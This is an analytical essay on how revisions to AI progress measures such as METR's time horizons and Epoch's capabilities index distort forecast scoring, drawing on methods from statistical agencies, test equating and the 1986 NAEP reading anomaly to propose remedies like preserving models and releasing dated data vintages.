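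The project gave four reasons of different kinds. The first, switching to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, was a re-measurement. The second, adding Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, brought in new events. Third, the forecasters lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), because METR's revised trend was faster, the new models continued the fast trend, and the two had analyzed the older data further. Fourth, Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

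The project didn't say how much each change contributed, so these comparisons are rough. METR's revision alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3. That is about as large as Lifland's whole change, though he may have given more weight to other evidence. Kokotajlo's requirement fell by a factor of three, which removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At one doubling every four months, that accounts for about six months of his shift of roughly a year and a half. The project's model is more complicated than a constant exponential, so separating the effects properly would require rerunning the model with one change at a time.

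In a later update, the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons by adding two indicators, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift* (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers). In the simplest version, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

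The new indicator also has measurement problems. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for current uplift, based on METR's second experiment with developers, which was losing its comparison group. A forecast that starts from 1.04 instead of 2 would need 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months. For revenue, the project estimates a tenfold rise for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fitting that relationship to one version of the index and then applying it to a score from a version that ran 3 points higher would make the predicted revenue 1.6 times what it should be.

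All three methods give similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the project finds somewhat encouraging. It also acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing the parameters.

### Scoring an old forecast

Suppose that, when GPT-5 came out, someone had predicted that the time horizon would double by the release of Opus 4.5. METR then put GPT-5 at 138 minutes, so the forecast was 276. The verdict depends on the vintage:

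| Scored against | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published value | 276 minutes | 289 minutes | 4% too low |
| Revised value | 276 minutes | 320 minutes | 14% too low |
| Growth in the revised series | 2.0× | 1.5× | A third too high |

The middle row is unfair because the forecaster started from a value on the old tasks, while the outcome comes from the new ones. The first row is the best test of how well the forecaster used the available data. The last row is more useful for deciding whether to trust a belief about the pace of progress, if the new series measures the same thing better. Reporting both is reasonable, but a contest should fix the choice in advance so that the organizers can't pick the vintage that suits the forecaster they favor.

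When a publisher changes the test itself, the latest data can be the wrong standard for scoring earlier forecasts. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the outcome was 40.7%. Under the same assumptions as for Tier 4, the record-holding model would score about 71% on the second version of the test, which would make an almost perfect forecast look far too low. The forecasters should be scored on the first version because that is the version they were predicting. However, their success is weak evidence that they understood how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

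Even on the first version, the baseline and the outcome were not measured in the same way. The survey gave forecasters OpenAI's own result for o3, about 24%, but the outcome came from Epoch's tests, in which o3 scored no more than 18.7%. The best score rose by 17 points from OpenAI's figure, but by 22 points if Epoch's results are used for both the baseline and the outcome.

An outdated baseline also explains part of the survey's largest miss. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If forecasters were multiplying the figure they saw, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about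 $22 billion from Epoch AI's figure. On that assumption, the outdated baseline accounts for a factor of 1.36 in the miss, and underestimated growth accounts for a factor of 1.40.

Forecasters who grade themselves can also change which predictions count. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Its later update put the pace at 70–90%, but by then it had dropped the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its compute predictions for late 2025. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look slower. The change from 65% therefore reflects the dropped predictions and the lowered estimate as well as new events. Kokotajlo uses the pace as evidence for his forecasts, and calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in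 mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, has a policy of never editing a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revising a verdict. It also publishes a justification for each verdict. Its 2026 edition graded ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits earn half credit, so readers still need to check how it graded the partial hits.

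## Methods for keeping a series comparable

Statistical agencies and testing companies have been changing their measures for about a century and have developed several ways to keep old and new values comparable. Nearly all of these methods require someone to collect or save data at the time of the change.

### Running old and new side by side

An agency can run the old and new measures together for a while. If the old measure gives O in this overlap period and the new one gives N, there are two simple ways to convert an earlier value x:

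ratio link: x × (N / O)

difference link: x + (N − O)

The ratio link assumes that the new measure was always the same multiple of the old one, while the difference link assumes it was always the same number of points higher. The two give nearly the same history if the indicator barely grows, but AI indicators usually grow fast. In this invented example, firms answer both an old and a new survey question about AI use in year 4. The last column shows the result the new question would have given in every year.

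| Year | Old question | Ratio link | Difference link | True value on the new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 14% | 9% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| 4 (overlap) | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

AI use actually grew 3.3-fold from year 1 to year 4, but the ratio link gives fivefold growth and the difference link gives 2.1-fold. The true gap between the two questions doubled, from 5 points to 10. The difference link assumes that the gap was 10 points throughout, while the ratio link assumes that it grew fivefold, in step with the answers to the old question.

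A second overlap, with both questions also asked in year 3, would let an analyst draw a straight line through the two pairs of values and extend it backwards. This gives estimates of 8.7% for year 1 and 14% for year 2, very close to the truth. But the line is sensitive to sampling error. If the new question had found 23% in year 3 instead of 22%, the estimate for year 1 would be 11.3%. The Census Bureau had no overlap when it reworded its AI question, so analysts couldn't calculate even one link directly.

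### Common questions and common test-takers

Testing companies write new versions of their exams because candidates would otherwise learn the questions in advance. They then adjust the scores for unintended differences in difficulty, a procedure called *equating*. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the simplest formula, which matches the average and spread of the two sets of scores:

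score on old scale = μ_old + (σ_old / σ_new) × (new score − μ_new)

Here μ is the average score on each version and σ is the standard deviation. If the average is 50 on the old version and 40 on the new one, with standard deviations of 10 and 8, a score of 48 on the new version is one standard deviation above average and corresponds to 60 on the old version.

The formula works only if the people who took the two versions were equally able. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes three ways to arrange the data. The same people can take both versions, but they may be tired by the second or have learned from the first. A tester can instead split a large group at random and give each half a different version. If the groups differ, both can take a shorter *anchor test*, which shows how much of the gap in scores comes from the people rather than the questions.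 The SAT, an American college entrance exam, has used anchor tests since the 1940s.

Linking scores is different from predicting them. If scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, a 48 on the new version may link to a 60 on the old one, but the best prediction for someone who scored 48 is 58, because high scores are partly luck. Predicted scores are therefore closer together than real ones. An analyst who uses a regression to convert one AI index into another shrinks the distances between models in the same way, and may make progress look slower than it was.

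Equating assumes that both tests measure the same thing and that one conversion works for every group. The second assumption failed when researchers linked North Carolina's mathematics test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal program that tests samples of American students. They had to shift the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups.

Links can also go out of date. In the early 1970s the government paid $1 million for a study that linked eight commercial reading tests, but publishers had changed the tests by the time the results came out. Changes in teaching can also make a link outdated. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council suggests that lessons gradually came to match the state tests, which had consequences for schools, so each new group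 of students found those tests easier. NAEP had no such consequences and stayed about as hard as before. An old conversion table would therefore give later students higher NAEP scores than they would have achieved on NAEP itself.

### Multiplying yearly changes

When the items in a series keep changing, an agency can compare only neighboring years and multiply the results. This is *chain-linking*:

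index in year T = 100 × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + g_T)

A chained index compounds the growth from each year to the next, measured on items that exist in both years, so no item has to last for more than two years. Growth of 30%, 20% and 50% in three successive years takes the index from 100 to 234 (100 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.5).

The United States adopted a chained method for its national accounts in January 1996. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) explains that the earlier method used fixed weights, which distorted growth figures for the distant past. Real output grew 2.7% a year from 1955 to 1959 in the data as of November 1995, but 3.2% a year in the August 1999 data, after the switch. Output in current dollars grew 5.7% a year in both, so the revision changed only how much of that growth counted as inflation.

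Chaining assumes that the items present in both years represent the rest. This assumption failed for Zhu's matched-model price index because much of the improvement came from models that had just entered the market. Errors also compound along the chain, so overstating each year's growth factor by 2% makes the index 22% too high after ten years.

The averaging formula can cause a further error called drift. Suppose two services cost $1 each, and the price of one rises to $2 and then falls back to $1. The average of the two price ratios is 1.5 in the first step and 0.75 in the second, so the chained index goes from 100 to 112.5 although both prices are back at $1. The geometric mean of the ratios avoids this, because the two steps are then 1.41 and 0.71 and cancel out.

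### Recalculating the past and saving the old version

An agency that changes a definition can recalculate earlier values under the new one. In October 1999 the US government began to treat software bought by businesses and government as an investment instead of an office expense. It revised earlier years too, which raised its estimate of average growth over the previous two decades. Recalculation is the cleanest way to remove a break in a series, but it works only if the earlier records contain the details the new definition needs, because a survey office can't go back and ask last year's firms a new question.

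Recalculation also replaces the numbers that people relied on at the time. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, therefore built a *real-time data set*, which stores the data as they stood in the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The bank had saved some of the data since 1991, but its staff and student interns had to type in most of the rest from printed publications. When they weren't sure a figure had been public on a given date, they left it out until they could confirm it.

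The archive shows how much revisions can change a single figure. The government first reported that real output grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the first quarter of 1977. The estimate rose to 9.6% after a revision in late 1980, fell to 5.6% by February 1986 and stood at 5.0% in 2000. Comparing only the first and last values would hide the large changes in between.

Researchers can use data vintages to judge past decisions by the figures available at the time. In October 1992, when officials were considering measures to stimulate the American economy, the data showed that it had grown at rates of 2.9% and 1.5% in the first two quarters of that year. By 2000 those figures had been revised to 4.3% and 4.0%, which on their own make it hard to see why officials were considering a stimulus.

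Vintages also allow a fair test of a forecasting method. Croushore and Stark gave a simple model only the data available in May 1975, and it predicted that output would fall by 3.0% over the next year. With later, revised data for the same period, it predicted a rise of 1.3%. A researcher who used the revised data would be testing a forecast that nobody could have made in 1975. A more complex model with seven variables was much less sensitive to the choice of vintage, although its forecasts still differed considerably at some dates.

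They also checked whether well-known findings still held after the data were revised. The results of a 1990 study by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott held up well. For example, the study reported a correlation of 0.82 between output and consumer spending, and newer data gave 0.88. Most results of a 1989 study by Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah also held up, but newer data gave a much larger estimate of the effect of a rise in demand on unemployment.

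An archive shows that a value changed between two vintages, but users need notes on methods and sources to find out why, so the archive alone doesn't make the vintages comparable.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-known warning about changing a measure comes from NAEP. In 1986 the reading scores of American 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have dropped sharply in two years, while those of 13-year-olds had risen slightly. Officials doubted the result. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's other subjects looked normal and that neither state officials nor commercial test publishers had seen a similar fall. NAEP officials delayed the results while they looked for a cause, and even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a test day, had upset the students.

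The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) had changed substantially since its 1984 reading test. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) describes plans to redefine age eligibility, test all three age groups in one spring period instead of at three points in the school year, and cover four subjects. The Educational Testing Service, which ran NAEP, was the first to investigate the anomaly in the 1986 reading results. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes in the assessment had contributed but couldn't estimate the effect from the existing data.

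A federal review panel also blamed the changes. According to *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988), the panel found that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. It suggested that this might have hurt weaker students most, since the gap between high and low scores had widened. The panel also thought that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. Stricter graduation rules may have led more weak students to drop out, a composition effect that would have raised the baseline average for the 17-year-olds still in school.

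Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the panel, argued that the declines were real and that a shift away from phonics might have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to students in 1988. This was a *bridge study*, an overlap created after the event. The calculation is a difference link:

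real change = (1986 score, new version − 1984 score, old version) − (1988 score, new version − 1988 score, old version)

In an invented example, the average score was 290 on the old version in 1984 and 278 on the new one in 1986. Students in 1988 averaged 290 on the old version and 281 on the new one, so the new version lowers scores by 9 points. Of the 12-point drop from 1984 to 1986, 9 points therefore came from the change of version and 3 were a real decline. This assumes that the new version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

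The real results, reported in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), followed a similar pattern. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and that students were back at their 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The quick recovery is evidence against Chall's explanation, because a harmful change in teaching would probably have lasted longer. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues found many small effects, none large enough on its own to explain the fall.

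Even then, NAEP didn't publish the 1986 results as part of its trend, because the researchers still didn't fully understand them. The report ended with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and it advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

A test that never changes becomes increasingly outdated, so NAEP maintains two programs. *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* describes a main assessment, which tests grades 4, 8 and 12 and can follow current teaching, and a separate trend assessment, which tests ages 9, 13 and 17 and has stayed relatively unchanged since 1990. *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, published by the National Center for Education Statistics, warns against comparing the two directly because they use different questions and sample students differently.

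When NAEP updated its trend test in 2004, it gave both the old and new versions that year. NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress* reports that about 14,000 students per subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test. Among other changes, the new version allowed accommodations for students with disabilities and those still learning English. Budget cuts can still interrupt a series with good methods. Anderson's *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* reports that the Department of Education didn't fund the test for 17-year-olds in 2025.

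### What is hard to carry over to AI

AI researchers already use some of these methods. The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from item response theory, which, Epoch AI notes, was originally used to compare students who took different exams. Giving the same models both tests should work very well because, unlike a person, a model can take the second test without being tired or remembering the first, provided that nobody trains it further in between. A model can also repeat each test many times.

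Old models can be re-tested only if they are still available. Once a company withdraws a model from its servers, outsiders usually cannot run it. METR left some old models out of its partial re-run for this reason, and others because they needed large changes to the testing software. Such changes can complicate the comparison, since better tools might reveal abilities that nobody could elicit from the model when it was new. A score obtained with modern tools is a fair measure of the model's underlying ability but a poor record of what users could do with it at the time.

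Common questions also soon become too easy to be informative. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the best models go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and in two and a half years on one as gradual as WeirdML. NAEP could keep its trend test mostly unchanged from 1990 to 2004 because the reading ability of an average 9-year-old changes far more slowly than the ability of the best models. Epoch holds two anchor models fixed, which preserves the scale's units but does not make a test informative again once models have outgrown it.

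A five-year comparison needs a chain of several tests. At 14 points a year, five years of progress is 70 points. Covering that range would take two tests like WeirdML or five or six like ARC-AGI laid end to end, and more with the overlaps needed to link them. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, five links have a combined error of about 4.5 points (2 × √5), or nearly four months of progress.

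Published questions can also get into training data, as those in SWE-bench Verified did. Keeping questions secret prevents models from memorizing them, but companies can still train on similar tasks. This is a stronger form of the Kentucky problem, because AI companies can aim their training at a particular kind of test much faster than schools can change their lessons.

Links between AI tests also rest on far fewer test-takers. NAEP's 2004 bridge study had thousands of students per version, whereas METR's full comparison of old and new tasks and software used only three models, which weren't randomly sampled. A conversion that works for one company's models may fail for another's, as happened with the two versions of OSWorld.

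Cost limits how many models testers can re-run. One full-budget run of Epoch's test of unsolved mathematical conjectures costs $20,400, so re-running 20 older models could cost about $400,000. Surveys avoid most of these problems because a statistics office can split its sample between two questions at any time and doesn't need old models to remain available.

### Remedies that remain feasible

Preserving every leading model for outside testing would be the best remedy, but it depends on the companies. They could keep retired models available to a few independent testers even if they no longer offer them to customers. Otherwise, testers can build a reference panel from open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The testers would also need to save the testing software and settings.

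These models can be useful even if they trail the best ones. Suppose an open model is 7 points behind the best model on Epoch's scale, or half a year at the recent pace. If the best model scores 50% on a new test, the open one should score about 19% if the test is as steep as ARC-AGI and 36% if it is as steep as WeirdML. Both scores are high enough to help place the test on the scale. The panel should include models from several developers with different strengths, because one company's habits could otherwise distort the link.

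Some models cannot be preserved, so testers should run the old and new versions of a benchmark on all the leading models while they are still available, even if the old version is about to be retired. METR's side-by-side runs in January 2026 show that this is practical on a small scale. Including more models would have strengthened the link between the two versions, and testing a model before its withdrawal takes much less effort than recovering it afterwards, which may be impossible.

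Testers can keep common questions private for shorter periods. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so secrecy depends partly on the developer's promise not to train on them. Testers can limit the damage from leaks by replacing some questions in every round and keeping enough of the others to link each round to the next. NAEP counts a new question towards the trend only after it has appeared in two consecutive rounds. AI testers following this rule would need rounds every few months, because with yearly rounds, a test whose scores rose as steeply as ARC-AGI's would be nearly saturated by the time its new questions counted.

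Testers could also keep a small, unpublicized test with no leaderboard, which companies would have little reason to train for. If scores rose much faster on the main benchmark than on this test, that would suggest the problem seen in Kentucky, although differences in content between the two tests could produce the same pattern.

The easiest remedy is to release a dated copy of the data with each update, which requires no cooperation from AI companies. A publisher can save the scores, the results of individual attempts, the list of questions or models counted, and the code that produced the estimates. It should keep private questions out of the public files but give each one a permanent label, so that readers can recalculate old scores after a correction. This is easier than the task Croushore and Stark faced in reconstructing decades of data from paper, because most AI series are only a few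 years old and already digital.

Saving the inputs is as important as saving the final table. With the inputs and code behind both of Epoch's published score tables, an analyst could run each set of inputs through each version of the code. The analyst could then separate the effect of new benchmark results from the effect of new rules without retesting any model.
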